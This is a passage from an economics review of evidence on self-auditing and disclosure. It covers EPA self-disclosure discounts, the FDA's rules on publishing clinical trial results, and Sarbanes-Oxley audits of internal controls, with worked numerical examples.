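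The disclosed violations were also less serious, judging by the fines the EPA proposed before any discount. These averaged $5,674 per violation, compared with $17,800 in administrative cases and $527,236 in civil court cases. In one large case, the telephone company GTE reported 600 violations, 511 of which were failures to tell authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The EPA waived $2.38 million and collected $52,264.

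The way the discount works may explain part of this pattern. Suppose the gravity part makes up a share x of the fine, and the firm thinks the EPA has a probability p of finding the violation anyway. Reporting removes the gravity part, so it pays if

**x > 1 − p**

A firm that expects a 30% chance of being caught will report a violation only if the gravity part is more than 70% of the fine. In GTE's case it was 98%, so reporting lowered the expected fine even if the chance of being caught was only about 3%. Failing to file a form saves a firm little money, so the gravity part is nearly all of the fine. A plant that has put off buying pollution equipment may have saved a great deal, and the EPA can still collect that amount even if the firm reports itself.

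Pfaff and Sanchirico offer other explanations. Missing paperwork may be cheaper to find than a leak. A firm that discloses illegal emissions may face private lawsuits, which are less likely over a form filed late. Some firms may also report trivial violations to win goodwill and avoid inspections.

These data don't measure how much firms looked for problems. A firm that finds a serious leak and quietly repairs it has done what the policy is meant to encourage, but it never appears in the data. Pfaff and Sanchirico acknowledge that nobody knows how many audits firms carried out without telling the EPA.

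### Privilege, immunity and pollution

Pollution data can reflect the effects of audits that firms did not disclose. In *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, Guerrero and Innes (2008) followed 93 industries across the 50 states from 1989 to 2003, with 22,408 observations. They examined how toxic air emissions and Clean Air Act inspections changed as states adopted different laws. Their method removes fixed differences between industries in different states and nationwide changes in each year.

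They expected privilege and immunity to encourage firms to audit, which helps firms catch problems early, but also to weaken the incentive to prevent problems. Complete immunity weakens that incentive most, because a firm that reports an accident pays only the cost of putting it right.

| State law | Toxic air emissions | Government inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Audit privilege | 8% to 16% lower | 5% to 15% lower |
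| Complete penalty immunity | 5% to 12% higher | 7% to 17% higher |
| Limited penalty cuts modelled on the Audit Policy | Lower, but not always statistically significant | 5% to 10% lower |

The ranges come from different versions of the statistical model. The abstract of the published paper, *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), repeats the results for privilege and sweeping immunity but doesn't mention the limited penalty cuts.

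Of the 22 states with complete immunity, 20 also had privilege. Adding the two estimates puts emissions in those 20 states about 4% below what they would have been with neither law. The harm from immunity appears only when the comparison is with privilege alone. Since most states with either protection had both, the separate estimates probably depend heavily on the six states that had only one.

The study also has no data on audits. Guerrero and Innes infer from the fall in emissions that privilege led firms to audit more, but the state legislatures' study found no difference in auditing rates. Both could be right if privilege led firms to audit more thoroughly rather than more often. Plants report their own emissions, so a change in how carefully they measure them could look like a change in pollution. Guerrero and Innes also assume the laws were unrelated to other causes of pollution trends,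 though legislatures chose to pass them.

### What makes firms come forward

Facilities seem to report their own violations in large part because they fear being caught. In *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, Toffel and Short (2007) summarise their earlier study, which found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or brought an enforcement action against them. Facilities were also more likely to do so if the EPA had singled them out in a campaign that combined an offer of leniency with closer scrutiny.

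In one of these campaigns, Friesen reports, the EPA wrote to about 1,000 organic chemical plants in August 1998 and gave them until the end of January to audit themselves and report what they found. It received only about 45 disclosures.

The link between inspections and disclosures suggests, but doesn't prove, that external audits and firms' own testing are complements in this field. A firm that reports a violation after an inspection may have started looking for violations, or it may have decided to disclose one it already knew about.

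Toffel and Short then found that regulators inspected facilities covered by the Clean Air Act less often after those facilities disclosed their own violations, especially if their past record was good. The EPA did not officially promise fewer inspections in return for disclosure, but one of its administrators told the researchers that the agency had to avoid seeming to be "picking on companies who participate in the Audit Policy".

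Fewer inspections would suit a firm that reports trivial violations to hide serious ones. Toffel and Short's other main finding is somewhat reassuring, because facilities that disclosed violations went on to have better compliance records. But Toffel and Short note that inspectors who think well of a firm may cite it for fewer violations. Firms also choose whether to disclose, and those that do may have been improving already.

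### Does leniency reward polluters?

Opponents of the Audit Policy say it protects polluters from punishment and so gives them less reason to obey the law. *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (Stafford, 2005) presents a model in which this can happen but the environment may still benefit.

Suppose a plant that neglects its duties has a 50% chance of breaking the rules, and regulators catch 40% of violations and fine it 500 for each one they catch. (These numbers aren't from the article.) Neglect then costs the plant an average of 100 in fines, so it will comply if compliance costs 80 but not if it costs 150.

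Now suppose the government offers leniency, so that a violation the plant reports costs it 100, including the clean-up. An audit costs 20. A plant that neglects its duties but audits itself and reports any violation now pays 70 on average. The plant that used to comply at a cost of 80 stops complying, as the critics fear. But the plant for which compliance costs 150, which used to neglect its duties without auditing, starts to audit and clean up any violation. Whether the environment gains depends on how many plants there are of each kind, and on whether cleaning up a violation is as good as preventing it.

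The law professor David Dana made a similar case against immunity in 1996, arguing that it would weaken firms' incentive to prevent and fix violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico reply that a regulator can reward firms for looking for violations without making pollution cheaper, simply by raising the fine for firms that don't look. They note that Dana ended up favouring higher fines for violations that outsiders detect.

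In the example, suppose the regulator charges 1,000 for a violation it finds itself and 200 for one that a plant reports. Auditing and reporting then costs 120 on average, while neglect without an audit costs 200. The first plant goes back to complying, which costs 80, and the second still audits. The critics' argument therefore holds for a discount on existing fines but not for a discount from higher ones.

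Firms must also still face a real threat of inspection. In Friesen's model, self-auditing reduces the number of inspections needed but never to zero, because firms audit themselves only if they might otherwise be caught. Encouraging self-audits isn't worthwhile if inspections cost too much compared with the damage they prevent.

### The policy in 2025 and 2026

The Audit Policy is still in force, and the EPA lists the same nine conditions and the same discounts. In 2015, the agency opened an online portal that processes routine disclosures automatically. Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018) reports that disclosures had since risen by 75%, to about 545 a year. More than half still concerned the emergency-planning law that dominated the early cases, so easier reporting didn't much change the kinds of violations firms disclosed. According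 to the law firm Goldberg Segalla, roughly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020.

Under the second Trump administration, the EPA has put more weight on self-disclosure and less on punishment. *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration* (D'Angelo and Green, 2025) describes a shift from adversarial enforcement towards helping firms comply. On 5 December 2025, the agency's enforcement office issued a "compliance first" memorandum, which calls for less reliance on formal enforcement (Geis and Patel, 2026, *Aligning With EPA's 'Compliance First' Enforcement Policy*). ArentFox Schiff's *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses* says that the new approach stresses the Audit Policy's continued importance.

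These two aims may conflict. If a firm's estimate of its chance of being caught falls from 30% to 15%, then under Pfaff and Sanchirico's condition it will report only violations for which the gravity part is more than 85% of the fine, up from 70%. The EPA would then receive fewer reports of the violations that save polluters the most money.

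## Drug trials after results had to be published

A company must test a new drug on people before selling it in the United States, whereas a chemical plant may operate without auditing itself. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence of trials. In Phase 1, 20 to 100 people take the drug, mainly to check that it is safe. Phase 2 tests whether it works in several hundred patients, and Phase 3 tests it in up to 3,000. About one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches the market.

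The Food and Drug Administration reads the results when a company applies to sell a drug, but the public used to see much less. Kao (2022), in *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, explains that the FDA publishes summaries of the trials behind the drugs it approves. The approval process doesn't require companies to publish anything about drugs that fail. Companies also run trials on drugs they already sell, for example to interest doctors in using a bowel cancer drug against ovarian cancer, and they usually don't have to send those results to the FDA.

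The best-known case of a hidden result is Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 because of its effects on the heart, after 80 million patients had taken it. Merck's own trials had shown years earlier that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks. Kao reports that Merck withheld those findings because it feared comparison with Celebrex, a competing drug from Pfizer.

### The 2007 law and the Final Rule

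Congress had already ordered a public registry in 1997 for trials of drugs for serious diseases, and it opened in 2000 as the website ClinicalTrials.gov. In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered at the start, and registrations immediately rose by 73%. But the entries showed only that the trials existed and didn't include their results.

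The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which was partly a response to Vioxx, required companies and universities to post a summary of results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of finishing a trial, with extensions in some cases. Phase 1 trials were exempt. Trials of drugs that the FDA never approved were also exempt, so the law didn't cover many of the failures that companies had most reason to hide.

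The law was also vague about timing, and many sponsors ignored it. Kao cites a 2011 analysis of 5,600 completed trials, which found that only 22% had reported results after two years. According to *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024), the FDA objected that the analysis included trials the law did not cover.

A regulation known as the Final Rule closed the main gap by requiring sponsors to post results whether or not the FDA has approved the drug. It covers trials completed on or after 18 January 2017. Sponsors must also post the full trial plan, the planned statistical analysis and details of any deaths. Phase 1 trials remain exempt.

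### Penalties that nobody has paid

A sponsor that ignores a formal notice for 30 days can be fined up to $10,000, plus $10,000 for every further day, according to CU Anschutz's *Q & A*, a guide for researchers at a University of Colorado medical campus. The government can also withhold research grants, which matters more to universities than to drug companies. A full year of daily fines would come to $3.65 million, about half a day's sales of Vioxx, which had annual sales of $2.5 billion. In Dahm and colleagues' model, the fine needed to stop a firm from hiding a result grows with what the firm gains by hiding it. If that is right, this fine is far too small for a successful drug.

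By spring 2026, the FDA had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 but only eight formal notices, and it had fined no one, according to the law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. The first formal notice came in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law (Arnall Golden Gregory's *I Know There Was Something I Forgot to Do*). When the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to impose fines, the agency agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused to commit to fines (Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*).

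The FDA has recently become more active. In March 2026, it wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about missing results. It said that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be subject to the reporting requirement had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. In October, it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

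Drug companies nevertheless published more after 2017. One possible reason is that a company applying to sell a drug has to certify that it has met its reporting duties, as McDermott points out. A false certificate could jeopardize an approval worth far more than the fine.

### What companies published and what they stopped doing

The studies of these rules measure different things. Kao asks when companies hide results. Hsu and colleagues study which projects companies dropped after the 2007 law, and Cunningham and colleagues study how fast trials moved after the Final Rule.

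| Study | Sample | Comparison | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kao | Trials started in 2007–2019 | Trials before and after the FDA approves a promising rival drug for the same disease; company trials against publicly funded ones | A rival's approval makes reporting 13% less likely |
| Hsu and colleagues | 6,537 new-drug projects at 1,056 companies, 2002–2012 | Diseases studied mostly by companies against those studied more by universities, before and after the 2007 law | Where the company share is 20 percentage points higher, 4.9% more suspensions and 6.5% fewer new projects |
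| Cunningham and colleagues | Company trials active in 2010–2019, including 12,720 in Phase 2 | Trials before and after 2017; company trials against others; trials with many related results pending against trials with few | Phase 2 results reported within two years rise from 68% to 78%; the median Phase 2 trial lengthens from about 700 to 900 days |

The Final Rule had its largest effect on the reporting of unsuccessful trials. Before 2017, companies reported 85% of successful Phase 2 trials within two years, but only 60% of unsuccessful ones. Afterwards, the figures were 92% and 75%. Reporting in the first year after a trial ended hardly changed. The increase came at the one-year deadline, when companies posted results from many unsuccessful trials at once. This timing strongly suggests that the rule caused the increase.

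Kao's result helps explain why companies had held failures back. In the models described earlier, a firm hides a bad result from its customers. Kao finds that drug companies also hide results from each other, and that they do so for strong drugs as well as weak ones. A rival can learn from a published trial which approach works, or use the trial to help challenge a future patent. Companies facing more competition also design their trials so that the results are less useful to rivals. A count of trials would not show this response, because the company still runs the trial but the public learns less from it.

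Hsu and colleagues find that companies suspended about 11% of projects a year on average, and that the rate was 4.7 percentage points higher after the 2007 law, allowing for differences between companies and projects. But a financial crisis began soon after the law and could also have raised the rate, so they compare the change across diseases. They assume that the journals' policy had already made most university results public, because university researchers want to publish in journals. If so, the law should have made the most difference for diseases studied mainly by companies.

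That comparison gives a much smaller number. The estimated difference in the yearly suspension rate is 2.7 percentage points, even between a disease studied only by universities and one studied only by companies. The difference appeared in the year after the law, with no sign of it beforehand.

There are two reasons to doubt that published failures caused it. The 2007 law exempted drugs that were never approved, so it required fewer failures to be published than Hsu and colleagues suppose. They may also overestimate how open universities were about their results. Cunningham and colleagues find that from 2010 to 2016, sponsors other than companies reported only about 20% of their Phase 2 trials within two years, compared with 68% for companies. If university results were still mostly hidden, the diseases that universities studied are a poor comparison group.

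After the Final Rule, trials ran more slowly and companies took longer to follow them with new ones. Before 2017, companies followed nearly 70% of Phase 1 trials with another trial of the same drug within a year. Afterwards, they did so for fewer than half. Phase 2 cancer trials that had been running for two years had about eight active sites each (hospitals or clinics treating patients) before the rule and fewer than four after it. The slowdown began in 2015 and 2016, when companies knew the rule was coming but it hadn't yet taken effect. Companies may have been preparing for it, or something else may already have been slowing trials down.

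Wang finds an increase instead. After the results of failures became more widely available, companies started more new trials, mostly on existing drugs.

### Why the results point in different directions

Cunningham and colleagues found that companies became less likely to start a Phase 2 trial when more drugs that act on the body in the same way failed, but more likely when more drugs for the same group of diseases failed, presumably because there would be less competition. The estimated effects are about 1.2 and 1.9 percentage points a month, respectively, for a one-standard-deviation change. These are implausibly large for a typical drug, whose monthly chance of starting a Phase 2 trial was only about 1%, so the directions of the effects are more informative than their sizes.

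Having to publish failures can therefore lower the number of trials in one part of the industry and raise it in another. Hsu and colleagues count only new-drug projects. If companies moved money from risky new drugs to familiar ones, both studies could be right even though Hsu and colleagues would record a decline and Wang an increase.

Even a clear fall in trials would be open to more than one reading. Suppose a company thinks its drug has a 30% chance of working. Success would be worth 100 and the trial costs 20, so the trial is worth 10 on average. (These numbers are illustrative.)

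Now suppose a law requires the company to publish a failure, which would cost it 15, perhaps through a lower share price. Failure is 70% likely, so the expected cost is 10.5, and the company cancels a trial that was worth running. The theory of disclosure predicts this kind of displacement.

In another case, publishing its own failure would cost the company nothing, but because of the law it learns that a rival's drug with the same mechanism has failed. It then estimates its own drug's chance of success at 10%. At those odds the trial would lose 10 on average, so the company cancels it. The registry again shows one fewer trial, but this time the law has saved money and spared patients a drug that probably doesn't work.

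Companies may also wait for each other. If the rival's trial is still running and has a 30% chance of success, the company can wait for the result. A success would raise its estimate of its own chances to about 77%, and a failure would lower it to 10%. By running its trial only after a success, the company expects to earn 17 instead of 10, less whatever the delay costs. This resembles the firm that lets an auditor do its searching. Waiting is sensible for one company, but if the rival also waits, neither learns anything.

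### How far the studies separate fear from learning

Hsu and colleagues study how companies reacted when rivals suspended projects. Before the 2007 law, a company was less likely to drop a project in the year after rivals dropped theirs in the same disease and phase, as one would expect if it saw a less crowded market. After the law, rivals' suspensions made a company more inclined to drop its own project than they had before. The change was concentrated among companies with few recent successes, which reacted mainly to the failures of companies with good records.

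That looks like learning, because a company that feared only publishing its own failure would have no obvious reason to care which rival had failed. But the comparison is between learning and competition and doesn't measure fear. A company could study its rivals' failures closely and still fear publishing one of its own. Hsu and colleagues attribute part of the slowdown in new projects to the loss of the head start that secrecy used to give.

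Cunningham and colleagues come closer to separating the two. For each cancer drug in Phase 2, they count the trials of drugs with a similar mechanism that have finished but not yet reported results. If companies are waiting to learn, they should slow down most when many such results are pending, and mainly after 2017, when they could expect rivals to publish. After 2017, having nearly three times as many results pending lowered a trial's chance of finishing in a given month by about half a percentage point, from an average of 1.8%. Before 2017, it made no clear difference. The data for this test stop before 2020, so the pandemic can't explain the slowdown.

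A company could also delay finishing a trial to keep its results from rivals, because the deadline for publishing runs from the day the trial finishes. It has more reason to do this in a crowded field, where many results are also likely to be pending, so this motive could produce a similar pattern. Cunningham and colleagues partly address this by controlling for the numbers of related trials that had started and finished. The effect of pending results on completions and active sites remains, which makes waiting for those results the better explanation.

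If companies feared how investors or patients would react to a failure, they should have slowed down even where there was little to learn from others. But where hardly any related results were pending, trials begun after 2017 finished about as fast as earlier ones. Across all trials, those begun after 2017 had about 1.5 fewer active sites on average, and the gap was still about one site where hardly any related results were pending. Fear could explain that remaining gap, but so could rising costs or a change in how companies run cancer trials.

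The two-year reporting rate for university and hospital trials rose from about 20% to about 60% after the Final Rule, a much bigger change than at companies, yet these trials slowed down little if at all. Filling in the forms therefore doesn't seem to delay research much. This comparison can't separate the effects of fear and waiting, though, because universities have less commercial reason for either.

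This evidence is weakest on the decision that matters most here, whether to run a trial at all. Cunningham and colleagues say that companies started fewer Phase 2 trials when related results were pending, but their tables comparing the periods before and after 2017 cover only trials already under way. A trial that a company never started because it feared the result would not appear in them.

Hsu and colleagues also try to judge whether the missing projects were a loss. Drugs whose development began after the 2007 law had 49% fewer reports of serious side-effects, or about 89 fewer per drug each year. This would fit companies abandoning their worst drugs earlier, but the figure isn't adjusted for how many patients took each drug. They then compare the 20 diseases responsible for the most lost years of healthy life worldwide. Between 2000 and 2016, the burden of disease rose by 4% in the group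 where drug development slowed most and fell by 8% in the other group. They estimate the possible loss at 7.6 million years of healthy life, and the possible gain from safer drugs at 10.2 million. With so few diseases and data from only two years, it isn't possible to tell from these estimates whether the law did more good than harm.

### What drug trials can say about audits

The rules of 2007 and 2017 let rivals, doctors and investors see more of the results of drug trials. The FDA already examined the trials behind every drug it approved, so these studies are evidence about mandatory disclosure to the public, not about adding a new inspector. If an auditor kept a company's results confidential, rivals would have no results to wait for, and much of the slowdown after the Final Rule might not occur. The company could still fear the auditor's reaction, especially if the auditor could block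 a sale.

Drug companies also have to do a minimum amount of testing to get FDA approval, and many other industries have no such requirement. A small response to disclosure among drug companies therefore doesn't imply a small response in other industries.

Trials are part of developing a drug as well as testing it. A company that suspends a Phase 2 trial is normally giving up on the drug, at least for that disease. The suspensions in Hsu and colleagues' study are therefore abandoned products as much as abandoned tests, whereas the worry about audits is that a firm will keep selling a product and stop checking it.

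The closest parallel is a trial that a company chooses to run on a drug it already sells. The company could skip the trial to avoid bad results that might hurt sales. Wang found an increase in trials of existing drugs, which is weak evidence that companies didn't do this, but some of those trials may have been attempts to win approval for a new use, which requires trial results. Kao, Hsu and Cunningham and their coauthors don't report separately on trials that companies were free to skip.

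## Company accounts and audits of internal controls

Company accounting has the longest history of mandatory external audits, and people who design audits for AI developers often use it as a template. The public usually sees only the auditor's conclusion, whereas the drug rules made results public.

Auditors can check whether a company's published figures are right, which is an audit of the accounts, and whether the company's own procedures would catch a wrong figure, which is an audit of internal controls. Suppose a wholesaler reports $10 million of inventory. To audit the accounts, an auditor might count a sample of the boxes. To audit the controls, the auditor would find out how often the wholesaler counts the boxes itself, and whether the clerk who keeps the count can also send boxes out.

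A company's accounts can be right even when its controls are poor, because nobody happened to make a mistake or because the auditor corrected the mistakes. *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)*, from the PCAOB, the regulator of American auditors, also counts less mechanical things as controls, such as the ethical "tone at the top" and the board's oversight. An audit of controls is therefore an outside check on how well a company examines itself.

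### What section 404 requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's investigative office, GAO, explains the two parts of section 404. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess every year whether the company's controls over its accounts work, and to publish their conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to test the controls and give a separate opinion. Managers can't call the controls effective if they know of a "material weakness", a flaw that could let a serious error into the accounts.

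Every public company must comply with 404(a), but many are exempt from 404(b). Exemption depends mainly on a company's public float, the value of the shares that outside investors hold. Companies with a float below $75 million are exempt, as are those with a float below $700 million and annual revenue below $100 million. Most newly listed companies are also exempt for up to five years.

The law requires managers to assess their company's controls, so that assessment isn't strictly voluntary. Internal audit departments aren't wholly voluntary either. Cohn (2026), in *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*, reports that the internal auditors' professional body opposes a plan to give newly listed companies up to five years to set one up. But companies still choose how thoroughly to examine their controls. The exemption from 404(b) lets researchers compare companies where only managers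 must assess the controls with companies where an auditor must test them too.

### Whether internal and outside auditing replace each other

Many economists have assumed that internal and external auditing are partial substitutes. Both help shareholders monitor managers, so a company that does more of one should need less of the other. Similarly, in the free-riding model described earlier, a firm searches less itself when it can leave the search to its auditor.

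Ettredge, Reed and Stone (2000) argue that the evidence for this view was unreliable, because earlier studies compared different companies at one time without properly accounting for the economic theory of substitution, in which buyers move from one good to another when their relative price changes. If outside auditors raised their rates by 20% and internal auditors' salaries stayed the same, a company that saw the two as substitutes would hire more internal auditors. This effect is easy to miss when comparing companies at one time, because a large bank needs more of both kinds of auditing than a small shop does.

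Ettredge and his coauthors looked instead at changes from 1989 to 1993 and found no systematic substitution between internal and external auditing. They also found that the relative price of the two hadn't changed, so companies had no reason to switch. Their result therefore weakens the case for the substitution view but doesn't disprove it.

David Hay and his co-authors found that controls, governance and auditing rise together, but only where regulation is lighter. A board that cares about accurate accounts may spend more on all three when it is free to choose. If so, the pattern doesn't predict what a company will do when the law requires an audit it didn't want.

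In *Some evidence on the impact of internal audit on external audit fees*, Hazami‐Ammar (2019) used a global survey of 2,160 internal auditors and found that companies with higher-quality internal auditing paid their outside auditors less, which suggests that internal and external audits are substitutes. But companies whose internal auditors worked longer hours paid their outside auditors more, which suggests that the two are complements. Hazami‐Ammar argues that good internal work lowers the risk of error, so the outside auditor charges less, while long hours signal that the company is willing to spend on auditing in general.

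Most of this research examines how a company's controls affect its outside auditor, whereas displacement would be an effect of the auditor on the company. Wehrhahn and Velte reviewed 71 studies, 52 of them American, in *The relationship between audit committees, external auditors, and internal control systems*. They conclude that better controls clearly lead to lower audit fees. They also cite studies in which experienced and competent auditors affect the quality of controls, but those findings are less consistent.

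The review treats a company that discloses weaknesses as one with poor controls. That is reasonable for judging the controls, but it is a problem for judging how hard a company looks for weaknesses, because a company that starts searching properly and discloses three old ones would appear to have got worse.

### Why audit fees say little about looking

An audit fee is the auditor's hours multiplied by an hourly rate, and neither the hours nor the rate measures the company's own work. Suppose an auditor works 4,000 hours at $250 and charges $1 million. If the company's internal auditors take over 1,000 of those hours, the fee falls to $750,000, although the total amount of checking is the same. If the auditor instead raises the rate to $300, the fee rises to $1.2 million, although no one does any more checking.

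The fee for auditing controls is also hard to observe. The auditor examines the accounts and the controls together and normally sends one bill, so GAO estimated the cost from companies that lost their exemption. Their total fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, and some exempt companies pay for a trial run before the audit becomes mandatory.

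Fees can also rise because of the auditor's regulator. One member of a company's audit committee told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing its controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that the fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the regulator's changing demands. The regulator's officials replied that the standard had been the same since 2007.

A company's spending on its own internal checks would be a better measure, but companies can't easily separate it from other spending either, because the same software and staff often serve other purposes.

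### When no outsider checks the controls

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, has proposed exempting many more companies from outside audits of their internal controls. Its proposal, *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), includes figures on what managers report with and without such an audit.

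| Company | Outside audit of controls? | Managers reported ineffective controls, 2021–2024 | Reported them in all four years | Later corrected a material error in the accounts, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (float of $700 million or more) | Yes | 5.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Medium | Yes, unless newly listed | 15.7% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Small or low-revenue | No | 41.8% | 24.9% | 5.4% |

The last column leaves out newly listed companies with special status, which corrected their accounts much more often.

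Exempt companies admit to weaknesses far more often than audited ones. That is awkward for the idea that a firm will keep quiet about its faults unless an outsider checks. Yet the comparison can't show how hard either group looked, because the share of companies that report a weakness depends on several things at once:

**share reporting = share with a weakness × chance of finding it × chance of reporting it once found**

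Suppose 50 out of 100 companies have a weakness, their managers find 60% of these, and they report all they find. That makes 30 reports. Now suppose an outside audit leads companies to repair most weaknesses before the end of the year, so only 20 still have one, and managers and auditors together find 90% of those. The number of reports falls to 18, even though the search has become more thorough. (These numbers are illustrative.)

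Repair probably explains part of the gap. The SEC points out that a weakness found and fixed within the same year may never appear in the managers' year-end report. Small, young and loss-making companies also have weaker controls to begin with, which explains some of the gap too. A company with two bookkeepers can't easily have one person approve payments, another make them and a third check the bank statement. This may be why more than two-thirds of the exempt companies that reported ineffective controls in 2024 had done so for four years running.

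Readers also can't tell from these reports whether managers or auditors found a weakness. Managers and auditors tell each other what they find before they publish, so managers who left the whole search to the auditor would file the same report as managers who found everything themselves. The SEC found only two cases in its data where managers and auditors disagreed about whether controls worked.

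In *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?*, Kinney and Shepardson (2011) followed small companies while the rules were taking effect. These companies disclosed substantially more material weaknesses when they had their first outside audit of controls. A first audit is informative because the company has had little time to improve its controls in response. But the increase alone doesn't prove the auditor was needed, since companies were also learning to assess their own controls in those years.

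Jennifer McCallen and three colleagues, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describe a study of companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015. Companies just above the $75 million threshold should be much like those just below it, except that an auditor tests their internal controls. The researchers estimate that this audit raised companies' overheads by 25% and audit fees by 50%. Companies whose controls were audited were slightly less likely to disclose weaknesses in them, which the researchers take as a sign that these companies put more resources into their controls.

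The gap in overheads was no longer statistically significant in 2009 and 2010, when regulators worried that companies had become less attentive to their controls. Regulators then pressed auditors to test controls more thoroughly, and from 2011 the gap was about as large as it had been in the early years. Companies therefore seem to have spent more internally when outside auditing became stricter, as they would if internal spending and outside auditing were complements.

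Overheads are a crude measure, though. They include office rent and advertising, and 25% is a lot for a company to spend on controls alone. The dip also came just after a deep recession, when companies had other reasons to change their spending. Some of the extra money may have paid for paperwork. Lawrence Cunningham (2025) told Congress that companies' controls had become "inadvertently designed for auditability". Similarly, in Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, an agency does more of the work its overseer can see and less of the rest.

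McCallen and her colleagues find no sign that the accounts became more reliable, as they should have if the spending had paid for a better search. Weaknesses reported by exempt companies predicted later corrections to the accounts just as well as those reported by audited companies. A 2011 study by the SEC's staff was more favourable, finding, according to the Journal of Accountancy, that companies with an outside audit of controls corrected their accounts less often and disclosed weaknesses more accurately. McCallen's study is more convincing on corrections because it compares companies of similar size, but it covers only small companies.

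Outside auditors also miss many ineffective controls. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. In 34% of cases, the auditor had warned of ineffective controls during the period of the error or the year before. In the other 66%, the auditor had approved the controls and changed that opinion only after the problem became public.

### What the exemption costs

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, find that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some exempt companies wrongly reported that their controls worked. Ge and her coauthors estimate that these companies lost $719 million in operating performance because they didn't fix the weaknesses in their controls. Their share prices also took longer to fall, delaying a $935 million decline in market value.

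The two costs shouldn't be added together. A delayed fall in the share price mostly moves a loss from people who sold in time to people who bought too late, while the $719 million is closer to a real loss. Managers who knew about an expensive weakness could have fixed it without telling investors. The weaknesses went unrepaired, which suggests that at least some managers hadn't found them, although others may have known and lacked the money or staff to fix them.

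A more recent exemption, which the SEC gave in 2020 to most companies with less than $100 million in revenue, seems to have done less harm. In *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (2019, revised 2024), McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues compared these companies with others just over the revenue limit. They found no evidence that the exempt companies went on to report more material weaknesses or make more errors in their accounts.

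If managers had stopped looking while their controls stayed the same, reports of weaknesses should have fallen. According to the SEC's summary, reports didn't differ significantly between the two groups. That result shows no sign of a large drop in searching, but managers could have searched less while controls got worse, leaving the number of reports about the same. Auditors also still checked the companies' accounts, and many low-revenue companies, such as biotech firms without a product to sell, have fairly simple books.

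According to the SEC, less than 6% of exempt companies chose to have their controls audited in 2024. In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, companies with good controls would buy an audit to set themselves apart, and investors would then distrust the rest. Cost is one likely reason this hasn't happened. Another is that investors can already read the managers' own report and may not think an auditor's opinion adds much for a small company.

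The SEC's 2026 proposal would extend the exemption to companies with floats of up to $2 billion, and to any company that has been reporting for less than five years. This would exempt another 1,596 companies, about 60% of those that now need the audit. They would include GE Vernova, an energy company with a float of $144 billion, as the law professor Georgiev (2026), who opposes the plan in its current form, points out. Evidence from small biotech firms is a poor guide to how such a company would behave. The SEC expects any effect on the newly exempt companies' controls to be gradual, because auditors have tested those controls recently.

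### The confirmation hypothesis

Audits may also encourage companies to say more. A manager who expects profits of $50 million next year can say so, but investors can't check a forecast when they hear it. They know the manager would like a higher share price and could have made the forecast up, so they may ignore it.

Investors can compare a manager's profit forecast with the profit the company publishes a year later. If nobody audits the published figure, the manager can adjust it to match the forecast, and investors can't tell whether the forecast was honest. If an auditor checks it, an exaggerated forecast will be exposed. Managers then have a reason to forecast honestly and investors have a reason to believe them, which makes a forecast worth making. Ray Ball proposed this "confirmation hypothesis" in 2001.

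Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar (2012), in *Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure as complements*, used data on audit fees and managers' forecasts to test whether companies that spend more on audits also disclose more voluntarily. Companies that committed to higher audit fees published forecasts more often, and their forecasts were more specific, timely and accurate. Investors also reacted more strongly to these forecasts. In a 2010 summary, Ball and colleagues say further tests suggest the risk of lawsuits doesn't explain the pattern.

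The test relies on audit fees, which may reflect a complicated business as much as a careful audit. Companies also partly choose how much auditing to buy, so one that plans to publish many forecasts may pay for a more thorough audit to back them up. That supports the idea that audits and forecasts complement each other, but it doesn't show what happens when the law requires an audit.

*Complementarity between Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure*, by Frankel, Kalay and colleagues, studies companies that had to change auditors when Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed in 2002. These companies then published forecasts more often, as the hypothesis predicts. But they may also have had more to explain than other companies, because investors had reason to doubt accounts that Andersen had approved.

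All of this evidence concerns what companies disclose. An audit can increase what they know only if they buy more information because they expect investors to believe them. Suppose better sales data would cost a company 10, and a credible forecast based on them would save it 15 in borrowing costs. The company will buy the data only if it expects investors to believe the forecast. If an audit makes the forecast believable, it increases information gathering even though the auditor never looks at the sales data.

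Many companies, however, already have such data because they need them to run the business. If their forecasts are credible, they can publish what they already know without gathering new information. Companies with higher audit fees make more accurate forecasts, which could mean that their managers know more, or only that they exaggerate less.

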